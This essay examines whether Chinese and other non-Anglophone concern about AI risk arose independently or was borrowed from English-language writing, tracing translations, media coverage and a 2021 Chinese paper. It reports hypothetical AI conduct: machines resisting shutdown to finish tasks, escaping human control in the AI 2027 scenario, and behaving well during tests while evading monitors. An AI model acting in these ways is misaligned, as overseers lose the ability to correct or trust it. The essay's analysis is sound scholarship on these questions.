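# Chinese and other non-Anglophone concern about AI risk: its sources and its independence

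## What is the worry, and why does it matter where people got it?

AI risk concern is the view that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe for humanity, for instance through loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The view took its usual form in English-language writing between the 1960s and the 2010s. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) recounts that some of China's most prominent computer scientists have also voiced it since about 2020. Researchers and philosophers in other countries where English is not the main working language have voiced it too.

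Chinese warnings about AI often sound much like American ones. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements from both countries. The Chinese material includes a Peking University paper arguing that an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process of machine self-improvement, would by default end in catastrophe. The American material includes Senate testimony by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, about machines whose goals include their own survival. Researchers under different governments may have looked at the same technology and independently seen the same danger, or the Chinese researchers may be repeating a conclusion first reached in English. Their agreement is much stronger evidence that the danger is real if they reached it independently.

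The collection is not enough to settle which it is. Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and they say they did not aim to be systematic. Their Chinese search terms included 生存风险 (existential risk) and 对齐 (alignment, making a system pursue what its designers or users intend). Both are equivalents of English technical terms, so the search would more readily find writers who knew the English literature well than writers who had reached a similar worry and described it in their own words.

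### The standard argument

The worry is that machines may become better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, may improve themselves, and may have goals that differ from ours, in which case people would find them hard to stop.

Three works in English shaped this worry. The British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, supplied the idea of machines that design better machines. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, put together the full argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A university outline from KIT, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, gives the book's central thesis as the claim that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an explosion in machine intelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, recast the problem in *Human Compatible* (2019) as a fault in the way engineers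 build AI, which is to give a machine a fixed objective and leave it to pursue that objective.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that machines may surpass people mostly on the grounds that there is no known barrier. He asks what evidence could show that no physical arrangement of atoms can outperform the human brain. He does not expect machines to overtake people at a single moment, since they are far ahead at some tasks and still behind at others. His claim is about what is possible, and he gives no date. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whose version of the argument many critics target, ties his to the year 2070, which gives sceptics a more definite claim to deny.

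Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design a better one, and that repeated self-improvement would leave human intelligence far behind. This also requires each improvement to make the designer more capable faster than it makes the next improvement harder to find, which the definition does not guarantee. Good thought people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

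The claim about goals has two versions. In *The Superintelligent Will*, a forerunner of the book, Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, so it gives no reason to think engineers will build the bad ones. Russell expects trouble in practice because people can almost never write down everything they care about. His best-known example is a system told to cure cancer as fast as possible, which induces tumours in every living person because that is the quickest way to run the trials.

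Bostrom argues that such a machine would be hard to stop because some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, including staying in operation and keeping one's present goals unchanged. He calls this second thesis instrumental convergence. A machine could resist a shutdown without fearing death, simply because it recognizes that it cannot finish its task once it is off. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, adds acquiring physical and computing resources to these aims. He traces the worry back to Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage.

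Philosophers still dispute these last two steps. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that power would help an artificial agent achieve many goals, but denies that such agents would therefore pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He observes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He also grants that machines will end up with somewhat undesirable goals, but finds no good argument that the errors will become catastrophically large. A system that values green tea a little too highly, for example, threatens nobody. When he put Russell's cancer case to GPT-4o, a language model, it refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence, since a reply to a hypothetical question shows little about how a system would act on a long task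 with real tools, but his main point does not depend on it. On the other side, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that critics such as Thorstad mainly find too little support for the claim that machines will seek power, and do not try to prove it false.

The origin of the argument has no bearing on whether it is true. But the argument is not a proof that readers can simply check, and few people can judge every step for themselves. Most rely to some extent on the judgement of experts, so they need to know how many of those experts reached their judgements independently.

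### Copying, checking and finding out for oneself

Suppose two newspapers report a factory fire, and both print the same news agency's text. A reader who has seen the first report learns nothing more about the fire from the second. The agency is a shared source, meaning something that shaped both reports and so makes their agreement less informative. If the second paper had sent its own reporter to the factory and the reports still agreed, that would be independent agreement, meaning agreement that still counts as evidence after allowing for what the papers have in common.

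Independent assessment is a case in between. The second editor receives the agency text, telephones the fire brigade, and would have dropped the story if the brigade had denied it. Her report began as a borrowed one, but it now adds evidence because the call could have gone the other way. A Chinese scientist is in the same position if he reads Bostrom in translation, tests each premise against what he knows about AI systems, and could have rejected the argument. To judge how much his verdict is worth, we also need to know about the scientists who tested the argument and rejected it, and a collection made up only of people who sounded the alarm leaves them out.

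Philosophers disagree about when a second person's agreement adds evidence. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* starts with a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at three classmates' answers. Two give the same answer and the third gives a different one, but if the student saw one of the two copy from the other, they no longer count as a majority. Barnett is responding to Jennifer Lackey, who argues that much depends on how the copying went. In her view, someone who first checked the answer, or at least the reliability of its author, adds some support by agreeing, and only someone who repeats it blindly adds none. Barnett accepts much of this but proposes a more general test, which is whether the second opinion could have been predicted from the first. If it could have been predicted with certainty, the two opinions together are no stronger evidence than one.

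The test can detect dependence even when nobody has copied anyone. Barnett imagines millions of people who tell the sex of a chicken from its strut, and one woman who goes by its head movements. Each method is right nine times in ten. If the millions say male and the woman says female, the odds are about even, because the millions all used the same method. The same could hold for scientists in several countries who each work honestly through the standard argument, since they may all miss the same hard-to-see flaw if it has one.

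People do not reliably make this discount unprompted. They tend to find several reports of one source as convincing as several sources, which psychologists call the "illusion of consensus". Open Forum's *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”* describes experiments in which the illusion shrank when researchers made it clear to participants that the sources had used different data and methods.

### Five things to agree on

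Two people who "agree about AI risk" may share a belief that a threat exists, an argument for it, an experimental finding, a probability estimate, or a policy priority. They may have arrived at each of these in a different way.

Agreement that a threat exists is the easiest kind to give. China and 28 other parties, including the United States and the European Union, signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which names problems of control among the risks of the most advanced AI. As Sheehan points out, Chinese officials also feared exclusion from international rule-making, and signing kept them involved. Sharing the argument for the threat goes further than agreeing that it exists, but people can adopt an argument in full from another country. Sheehan identifies Wen Gao, the director of a major Chinese AI laboratory, as a co-author of the Peking University paper, and remarks that its claims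 were already familiar from debates among researchers worldwide.

According to Sheehan, Chinese research on AI safety often builds on work from Western universities. A laboratory that takes its question from a foreign paper may still get its own experimental result, because the system it tests might have behaved differently.

Even people who accept the same reasoning assign different probabilities. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2024, three years after his paper, Gao described human-level AI as a distant possibility, while Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a Turing Award winner, called for an urgent shift of research effort towards safety. But policy priorities sometimes match too closely for chance to explain. In 2023, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety asked leading developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In a joint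 paper that year, Yao, Bengio and others asked technology companies for the same fraction. Yao put his name to both texts, so they are not independent opinions on the figure.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

Chinese statements are also hard to interpret because the word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety", which in English suggests protection against accidents, and "security", which suggests protection against deliberate attack. A draft standard for chatbots and similar services (生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求), released by the Chinese standards committee TC260 in October 2023, has been translated both ways. The committee's own English version uses "basic security requirements". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published its translation as TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), and explained in a note that the text deals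 mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems. CSET's translation of the final version, *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, uses both words in one title, with "Basic Safety Requirements" under the heading "Cybersecurity Technology". Both "safety" and "security" there translate *anquan*.

A reader would not guess the contents from either English word. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), the final standard lists 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. But Wasil and Durgin quote a passage from a 2024 version that tells providers to be wary of models that can deceive humans or copy or modify themselves. This series of documents therefore uses the same word for both censorship and loss of control.

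A slogan is even harder to interpret. Chinese leaders have long called for AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable, and *anquan* can mean either "safe" or "secure." The choice of translation affects whether the demand seems to be about how machines behave or who commands them. Sheehan concludes from the context that the leaders had national security and sovereign control in mind. He writes "safety/security" wherever the meaning is unclear, as does the translator Jeffrey Ding in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

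In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw in it a surprising consensus with Western developers on catastrophic risk. China Media Project objects that ten of the signatories had also contributed to the standard, and infers that the pledge puts political security first. The overlap shows that these ten firms work with the official meaning of the word, but they may also fear losing control of their systems. The word *anquan* alone doesn't show whether a speaker is worried about catastrophe, so it is safer to go by the hazard they name.

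### How to tell where a warning came from

Five kinds of evidence bear on the origin of a warning, and each can mislead on its own.

- The date can rule borrowing out, because nobody borrows from a work that does not yet exist. A later date proves little, especially for scientists who read English and had no need to wait for a translation.
- Works cited are the most direct evidence of borrowing. Speeches and interviews seldom have any, however, and an author may cite a famous book out of courtesy after reaching the view by another road.
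- Vocabulary gives much away, as when a Chinese author uses 对齐 for the goals of machines. One has to check it in the original, because a translator who reaches for the established English term can make a home-grown idea look imported.
- The structure of the argument is harder to pick up by accident. Gao's paper moves from self-improvement to an intelligence explosion to catastrophe as the "default result", which is close to Bostrom's order and even to his wording. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whom Wasil and Durgin also quote, asks why a superintelligence should treat humans kindly if humans do not treat other forms of life kindly. Moral example plays no part in the standard argument, so his remark gives a reason to look for a different source.
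- An author's known contacts show opportunity, and influence may run either way along them. Yao spent thirty years at American universities and returned to China in 2004, but by Sheehan's account he began to raise AI safety in public talks only around 2020.

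## Which English-language writings reached Chinese readers, and how?

In January 2015 the American blogger Tim Urban published a long essay on the road to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual tasks. A Chinese translation followed in February under a bolder title, 人工智能达到奇点——最强论证文三部曲, roughly "AI Reaches the Singularity: A Trilogy with the Strongest Arguments". It spread widely on WeChat, an app many people in China use both to chat and to read the news.

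These dates come from William Wang (2015), who attacked the essay in *奇点理论* ("Singularity Theory"), published in the June issue of the Chinese computing society's magazine. Wang, then a doctoral student in AI at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, wrote because many readers had come away from the essay asking whether AI would soon leave humanity with nothing to do but wait for death. He gives no figure for the essay's readership.

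### The first wave and its critic

A "singularity" here is a moment when machines overtake human intelligence and upend society. Wang traces the idea to Vernor Vinge, an American science-fiction writer who predicted in 1993 that the means to build superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he set the date at 2045 and predicted that people would merge with machines and live forever. Wang refers to the book by a Chinese title, 奇点临近, but his reference list gives the English edition, and he cites a page from it.

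Wang calls singularity theory junk science for three reasons. First, it has no mathematics, measurable quantities or repeatable experiments, so it fails the American National Academy of Sciences' definition of a scientific theory. Second, he considers its main promoter, Kurzweil, a salesman. Wang found nothing by Kurzweil or about the singularity in the paper archive of the leading international AI association, while Kurzweil's business sold expensive longevity pills. Third, he argues that the AI of 2015 was too weak to frighten anyone. Speech recognition failed on children, old people and strong regional accents, and programs translated Chinese into English badly. He says people have "no need to worry at all" (完全没必要担心) about their safety.

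The first objection is fair against a dated prophecy, but it has less force against the weaker, undated claim that machines could one day surpass people. Kurzweil's pills have no bearing on either claim. The third objection has held up worst. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of American forecasters published in April 2025, describes machines escaping human control within a few years. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a study from the same month, found only one full Chinese translation, apparently made by Google's language model Gemini 2.5.

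Wang also leaves out the question philosophers argue about most, which is what goals such a machine might have, although he quotes Urban's closing question of whether the new machine god will be a kind one. He cites neither Good nor Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* had come out the year before. Wang assessed the argument independently and rejected it, but the version he assessed was mostly Kurzweil's. Like the argument itself, his grounds for rejecting it were largely American. Besides the Academy's definition, he used a 2010 CBS article accusing Kurzweil of selling junk science and a Carnegie Mellon professor's opinion that computers could not yet say what the word "buy" means.

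### Papers and books

A much fuller version of the argument about goals also exists in Chinese. *人工智能作为全球风险中的积极和负面因素* ("Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk"), by the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), set out most of the steps that Bostrom later made famous. The Californian research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded hosts the Chinese text on its website. The text carries the date of the English draft, 31 August 2006, but no translator's name or translation date, so it cannot help to date anyone's views. Its presence on the institute's website also does not show that many people in China read it.

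Yudkowsky warns in the paper against jumping from what a machine could do to what it will do. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but nobody concludes that the future will be full of cheesecake, because the machine would also need a motive to bake it. He thinks people make the same jump when they assume that a clever machine will cure diseases, or that it will attack us. He then compares Good's idea of self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The physicists added material slowly and evenly, but once each neutron produced slightly more than one successor (1.0006 on average), the reaction doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994 it would have died away. He argues that a machine that improves itself could cross a similar threshold, after which its intelligence would grow very fast. If its goals took no account of people, it could destroy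 them without hating them, because it could use the atoms in their bodies for something else.

The comparison is an analogy and gives no reason to think that machine intelligence has such a threshold. But Yudkowsky does reply in the paper to reassurances like Wang's. He says it is a mistake, possibly a suicidal one, to put off the problem because powerful AI does not exist yet, since a solution may take many years and the technology may arrive with little warning. Like Wang, he had searched the technical literature and found almost nothing on the subject, but he took this as a sign that researchers had neglected a danger, where Wang had taken it as a sign that the idea was worthless.

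The translation also makes it harder to trace a warning by its vocabulary. Yudkowsky wrote before "alignment" became the standard term, and the Chinese text uses 友好人工智能, "friendly AI". For existential risk it uses 生存危机, literally "survival crisis". A Chinese author who learned the argument from this text might use neither 对齐 nor 生存风险, the terms that Wasil and Durgin searched for. The absence of these terms is therefore poor evidence that a warning originated in China.

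Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* reached readers of traditional Chinese characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong, as *超智慧*. A Taiwanese bookseller that stocks the 2016 English reprint lists the translation beside it with the subtitle AI風險的最佳解答 ("the best answer to AI risk"), which is much more cheerful than the English subtitle or the book itself.

A Hong Kong librarian who recommended Bostrom's *超智慧* in 2025 admitted to never having thought seriously about machines taking control, because the technology had seemed decades away. After DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released a cheap model that rivalled the best American ones, the librarian began to wonder whether superintelligence might be only a few years off, and pointed readers to Bostrom's chapters on how to control it. A new Chinese model had led the librarian to take seriously a foreign argument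 that was more than ten years old.

Some books and essays circulate in China in English, so a list of Chinese editions would miss part of what Chinese readers saw. Douban, a site where Chinese readers catalogue and review books, has a page for the 2018 English paperback of *Life 3.0* by the physicist Max Tegmark. The AI ethics website of the University of Science and Technology of China carries the English-language essay *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*

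Later bestsellers brought different arguments. *我们重新来到奥本海默时刻* ("We Have Come Back to an Oppenheimer Moment"), published in the Chinese newspaper supplement 读品周刊 in September 2024, presented *Nexus*, by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, as a book about the threat of AI to humanity. Harari starts from the history of information. Printing needs people at every step, because books pass from person to person, whereas AI can produce ideas and make decisions by itself. Once AI systems exchange information directly, people drop out of the network and may no longer understand what happens in it. This is a worry about loss of control, but it doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion or on a machine with one fixed goal. Someone who learned to fear AI from Harari and someone who learned it from Bostrom agree on the threat but share less of the reasoning than it seems.

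By 2018 the subject had also entered Chinese corporate and official publishing. Jeffrey Ding, in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), disputed the common Western belief that hardly anyone in China discussed AI safety or ethics. His example was a new book of about 500 pages by the research institute of Tencent, which owns WeChat. Some of its chapters call for more awareness of AI safety. Ding told the McKinsey Global Institute that Tencent had written the book with a think tank under China's industry ministry. But the word *anquan* is broad, so a call for "safety awareness" could refer to many hazards and is not enough to count as AI risk concern.

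Because few Western analysts had read such texts, Ding began to translate parts of the book and email them to colleagues, and the emails grew into a weekly newsletter. Chinese researchers could read English writings without translations. This imbalance makes it more likely that an idea found in both languages passed from English to Chinese. It also means that English-speaking readers may have missed ideas that Chinese authors developed independently.

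### Four essays since 2024

Calvin Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, found 61 primary sources in mainland Chinese coverage of four recent Western essays, all of which predict superintelligence within a few years. Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical who reads Chinese, did the work during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

| Essay | Main idea | Chinese articles | Likely readers in total |
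|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner | The United States should keep its lead through a Manhattan Project for AI | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | States may deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | A scenario in which the United States and China race to superintelligence | Over 20 | Over 1 million |
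| "The Adolescence of Technology", by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic | The main dangers of powerful AI and how to defend against them | Over 20 | Over 1 million |

Most of the individual items had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. The best summaries came from AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心), two WeChat accounts devoted to AI. Each has millions of followers, and mainstream sites regularly republish their articles. AI Era covered Amodei's essay the day after it came out. The busiest discussions were on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where threads about *AI 2027* drew nearly 200,000 views and threads about Amodei's essay nearly 280,000. Large financial and technology outlets wrote about all four essays. State-affiliated bodies took less interest. The Paper, a state media outlet, ran pieces on two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank discussed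 a third.

Some of the attention had nothing to do with risk. Aschenbrenner's essay received a second wave of coverage about a year after publication because his hedge fund had made money. Duff suspects that coverage grew over time partly because DeepSeek's success in early 2025 made very powerful AI seem closer.

He describes the coverage as serious and sympathetic. His main figure supports "serious" better than "sympathetic", because in 85% of the sources, or about 52 of the 61, the writers summarised arguments without taking a position on them. Some readers did respond strongly. One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in a car whose front wheels are already over a cliff, though one comment is little evidence of how many others felt the same.

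Some of the articles also drew on other coverage rather than the originals. The 2025 study of *AI 2027* examined nine Chinese items from the first few days after the report was published, and several of them give its length as 76 pages instead of 71. This shared mistake is good evidence of copying, because writers who had each opened the report were unlikely to make the same error. A count of articles therefore overstates how many people looked at the original and decided that it deserved attention.

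Readers debated the AI 2027 report more openly than journalists did. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* describes a Zhihu thread with 155,480 views and at least 36 replies. Some contributors dismissed the forecast as semi-science fiction meant to sway American policy. One, Hu Yiming, accepted that AI might progress fast but questioned the forecasters' assumptions about how hard alignment would be. Another took the scenario more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had turned out well. A blogger, Liu Wei, objected that the forecast overlooked shortages of energy and data. These last three did more than repeat what they had read, since Hu and Liu examined the forecast's reasoning and the other contributor considered its author's record.

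### What editors cut

All four essays discuss rivalry between the United States and China at length, but only about 26 of Duff's 61 sources (43%) mention it, nearly always in passing. The share was 60% for *AI 2027*, whose plot is hard to retell without a race. It was 18% for Amodei's essay, which names the Chinese Communist Party as a threat and warns of an AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare.

The changes ranged from a replaced phrase to a missing paragraph. A headhunting firm that translated Amodei replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a Chinese financial outlet, published a nearly complete translation that omitted the paragraph singling out the Party but kept his general account of how authoritarian rulers might misuse AI. AI Era summarised *AI 2027* with a timeline that left out every Chinese event but still ended in December 2027 with an AI system consolidating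 its power and people having only months left to control their own future.

Duff thinks that writers and editors made these choices themselves. The English originals remain freely accessible in mainland China, and some Chinese pieces discuss the passages about China, which would be surprising if officials had ordered those passages removed. The earlier study also suggests that authors may have censored themselves for fear of losing their accounts. Duff adds a commercial motive, since an audience keen on new technology may find geopolitics dull.

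Some writers kept the politics but disguised it. Liu Wei wrote "East Big" (东大) instead of "China" when retelling how, in the scenario, Chinese spies steal an American model and a Chinese AI betrays its makers. Another blogger presented the whole report as a science-fiction story and kept even the references to Taiwan. That post had 24 views two weeks later, while the widely read versions were the edited ones.

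In *AI 2027*, developers press on after seeing signs that their systems may be turning against them, because the United States and China are in a race and each fears that the other will win. A version that leaves out the race still has the machines escape control, but it doesn't explain why nobody stopped in time. One writer for Tencent News kept the claim that humanity's fate depends on "adversarial misalignment" but presented it as a matter between large AI companies, without mentioning states. An American and a Chinese reader who both say they agree with *AI 2027* may therefore both believe that machines could escape control, yet have quite different ideas about what has to change.

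The cuts may also have made the argument easier to accept. Many commenters on Zhihu rejected *AI 2027* because they found it hostile to China. Their reaction is understandable, but the perceived hostility is no evidence against the claim that AI could escape control. The edited versions kept that claim and left out the politics. This also removed a reason for suspicion, because readers who never saw the politics could not ask whether it had shaped the forecast.

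Chinese versions did not always keep the loss-of-control argument. An account on Bilibili, a Chinese video site, uploaded 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with two of the forecasters and left out the sections on misalignment and the race with China. The study takes this as a sign of editorial caution, but an uploader who stopped after the first four sections would have produced the same video. Liu Wei's post leaves out the ending in which people keep some control, which makes disaster look inevitable. Duff counted how often writers mentioned the rivalry with America but gives no matching count for loss of control. The claim that Chinese versions kept the loss-of-control argument and dropped the rivalry therefore rests on examples, most of which fit it.

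The Chinese version of Yudkowsky's paper is a useful comparison because his own institute published it outside China. It keeps a passage that uses communism as an example of how decent people cause disasters. Yudkowsky says that many early communists were clever and honest, expected their system to make people happy, and were wrong. He says programmers who built their favourite political system into a machine could make the same mistake.

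### Readers and scientists

Duff's study covers what the Chinese public could read, and provides much less evidence of what Chinese scientists believe. He suggests that contributors to AI Era and Synced may influence officials and staff at leading AI companies. He cites Sheehan's research on how Chinese academics, journalists and corporate researchers digest foreign debates and feed them into regulation. This makes the influence plausible, but view counts do not show who read the articles, and a scientist who read a summary may soon have forgotten it.

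The choice of material also limits the study. Duff began with four Western essays and looked for Chinese responses to them, so he could not have found a warning that a Chinese author had thought of independently. To learn how much of the Chinese discussion is imported, a researcher would have to start with a sample of Chinese writing on AI risk and trace each piece to its sources.

Even Chinese coverage of a plainly foreign event can carry views that came partly from Chinese experts. In April 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on existential risk from AI, where the speakers included two prominent Chinese academics, Yi Zeng and Xue Lan. A Chinese commentary that appeared on several sites afterwards stressed Sanders's fears and his proposals for a treaty. Chinese readers who took these for an American view would not have known how much Sanders had drawn on the two academics.

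The four essays cannot have prompted Yao's and Gao's warnings about AI risk, because both men had given them by 2021, several years before the earliest of the essays. Urban's essay and Kurzweil's book came early enough to have influenced them, but so did much else. Urban's essay circulated widely on WeChat in early 2015, but this did not bring quick agreement. Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in August 2024, dates the marked change in how China's AI community discussed safety to the preceding two years.

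## What did Chinese AI scientists argue before 2022, and from what sources?

On 7 January 2015, a month before Urban's essay appeared in Chinese, Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, published 人类能制造出“超级大脑”吗? ("Can Humans Build a 'Super Brain'?") in the newspaper China Reading Weekly. Huang thought humans could, and he mostly looked forward to it.

### A hopeful forecast

In *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Karson Elmgren (2026) describes how Huang reached this view. Huang saw no fundamental obstacle to copying the human brain closely, either in hardware or as a simulation. He thought the copy would have better components than nerve cells, need no rest, and be able to work with any number of other machines and improve itself repeatedly. He expected technology to keep advancing exponentially and forecast that by 2025 people would know whether machines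 could surpass humans, but experts were still arguing about it that year.

Huang hoped that a super brain would be less narrow-minded than people, and that humanity could escape its physical limits and merge into the machine's further evolution. He conceded that he might be too optimistic and that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". Because he left the question open, the article does not yet amount to concern about AI risk.

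The date rules out the Chinese version of Urban's essay as a source, but not earlier warnings. Bostrom's book had come out in 2014, and in June of that year the newspaper Science and Technology Daily reported the physicist Stephen Hawking's remark on American television that AI might become a real danger before long.

Huang ended with Alan Turing's observation, in Classical Chinese, that we can see only a short distance ahead but can see much there that needs to be done. Zhu Jiaming opens *科學的科學* ("The Science of Sciences", 2024) with the same sentence and gives its source as "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", the 1950 paper in which Turing asks whether machines can think. Turing made his remark about machines taking control a year later, so the quotation connects Huang to the English-language tradition of AI research but not to its warnings.

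The article's argument is structured more like Kurzweil's than Bostrom's. Huang and Kurzweil both reason from exponential progress and look forward to a merger of people and machines. Elmgren adds that since 2015 Huang has kept his forecast for human-level AI close to 2045. Kurzweil predicted the singularity for that year, which appeared on the cover of the Chinese edition of his book. But 2045 is also exactly thirty years after 2015, so the match may be a coincidence.

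Huang's belief that engineers can copy a brain probably owes more to his own work on neurocomputers, machines whose parts exchange brief pulses as nerve cells do. He published papers on them in 2017 and 2019. His judgement adds some support to the first step of the standard argument, that machines may come to surpass people. Russell bases that step mostly on the lack of any known barrier, while Huang had a particular route in mind. But a researcher is likely to think well of the route he has chosen, and Huang's judgement has no bearing on what goals the machine would have.

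### Should anyone build strong AI?

Other Chinese scientists expected less from machines. After the program AlphaGo beat a human champion at the board game Go, Zhang Wenqiang, who directed an AI laboratory at Fudan University in Shanghai, said that it would be difficult for machines to replace the human brain. He thought people would ultimately stay "in whole control". In May 2017 Huang joined a panel in Beijing on whether deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, could lead to general AI. Huodongjia's record of the session, *2017GAITC唇枪舌战* (2017), shows that researchers were already debating the question before large audiences.

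The best-known exchange, about strong AI (强人工智能), followed in early 2018 in the computing society magazine that had printed Wang's attack on the singularity. Strong AI is the usual Chinese term for what English speakers mostly call artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, wrote in the January issue, and Huang replied in February.

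*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) summarises Zhou's and Huang's positions. Zhou held that recent progress had all come from narrow AI, which handles one kind of task at a time. He said that mainstream researchers were not aiming at strong AI and, because of various concerns, advised against actively pursuing it. Huang answered that humanity cannot remain satisfied with weak AI and that nobody can halt the evolution of intelligence. He added that the deepest scientific questions, such as the mystery of consciousness, were still open. Huang is one of the paper's seven authors, so its few lines on Zhou's case were co-written by his opponent.

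Zhou's claim that researchers were not working towards strong AI is independent of his advice to leave it alone. If the claim was true, the advice would matter only to someone who thought researchers might change course and succeed. The summary does not specify his concerns, so he may have meant loss of control or something much narrower.

Zhou and Huang are hard to classify as either worried or confident. Zhou doubted that the field was heading for strong AI, but still wanted researchers to stay away from it. Huang wanted them to go on, but later put his name to a prediction of catastrophe and, in 2023, to an open letter calling for a pause. The summaries contain no evidence that either man drew on Bostrom or any other foreign author. Huang's remark about the evolution of intelligence returns to a theme from his 2015 article.

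*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports a survey of 1,032 people in China on that question, conducted in mid-2021. Huang had joined the early discussions about the survey.

### The 2021 paper

The paper by Liu Yuqing, Huang, Gao Wen and four others, about machines escaping human control, appeared in June 2021 in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The editors grouped it with articles on AI *anquan* and "independent and controllable" development (自主可控), a phrase that normally refers to freedom from dependence on foreign technology rather than to human control of machines.

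Gao's signature drew the most attention. According to Sheehan, he is the only scientist who has led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body. His name comes last of the seven and Huang's second to last, where laboratories usually list senior members, so junior colleagues may have written much of the text. Whoever wrote it, the paper counts as one statement rather than seven.

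Liu and colleagues trace the danger to three sources. The first is that people cannot see how a machine reaches its conclusions. Doctors can estimate a diagnostic system's reliability from its past results, but they cannot fully trust it if they don't know which factors it considered. The second is faulty algorithms and hardware. They cite a European rocket that failed because a number had more digits than the hardware could hold, and a sudden Wall Street crash caused by a wrong assumption in trading software.

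Liu and colleagues call the third source the uncontrollability of consciousness. People may have good control over the first version of a machine. But the machine could then write the rules for its own development more efficiently than people can, and repeated self-improvement would take it far beyond human understanding. Liu and colleagues also expect that the machine would get much better at changing the world once it became conscious.

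They then propose to assess a system's risk by its ability, motivation and behaviour. They place the critical point for ability at the moment when computers can design intelligent machines without human help. They see no need to worry about the motivation of a machine that is still weak and under control, but once it is conscious and surpasses people in every ability, they say, nobody can be sure that it will keep obeying. They also warn that early tests of behaviour are a poor guide to later reliability, because a capable machine can adapt its actions to its situation. They call this an assessment system, but it has no scale, threshold or test, so a laboratory could not use it to decide whether a given model is safe.

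Liu and colleagues propose defences in two stages. During research, scientists should model AGI on the human brain and look for mathematical explanations of how neural networks work. They should impose explicit rules on the part of the system that chooses actions, because the part that holds its values is too complex to constrain directly. "Trusted computing", a cybersecurity technique that Liu and colleagues compare to an immune system, would monitor the machine's behaviour, and people would interrupt the machine when it departed from approved values. Designs, training methods, datasets and safeguards should follow common standards.

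The list is longer once AGI is in use. It includes deepfake detection, checks on components from outside suppliers, international cooperation, training specialists, and giving the AGI suitable motives and human values.

The warning about tests casts doubt on the plan to monitor actions. A machine that can behave well strategically during tests may also be able to choose actions that each follow the rules but together amount to something its makers would have forbidden.

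### Twenty-three references

Liu and colleagues cite 13 works in Chinese and 10 in English, but the paper looks less Chinese when one sorts those works by subject.

| Subject of the work | In Chinese | In English |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers of advanced AI and ways to control it | 0 | 4 |
| What strong AI is, whether it is possible and whether to pursue it | 5 | 0 |
| Brain-like computers | 2 | 1 |
| Machine-learning methods and deepfakes | 1 | 4 |
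| Rocket failures and high-speed trading | 2 | 0 |
| Government policy | 3 | 1 |

The four works on the dangers are Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, Isaac Asimov's robot stories, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), whose first author was Dario Amodei. Liu and colleagues mention the last only in passing, as an example of American work on the subject. They take from Tegmark an image of human skills as a landscape, which he got from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Harder tasks lie on higher ground, and a rising sea marks what computers can already do.

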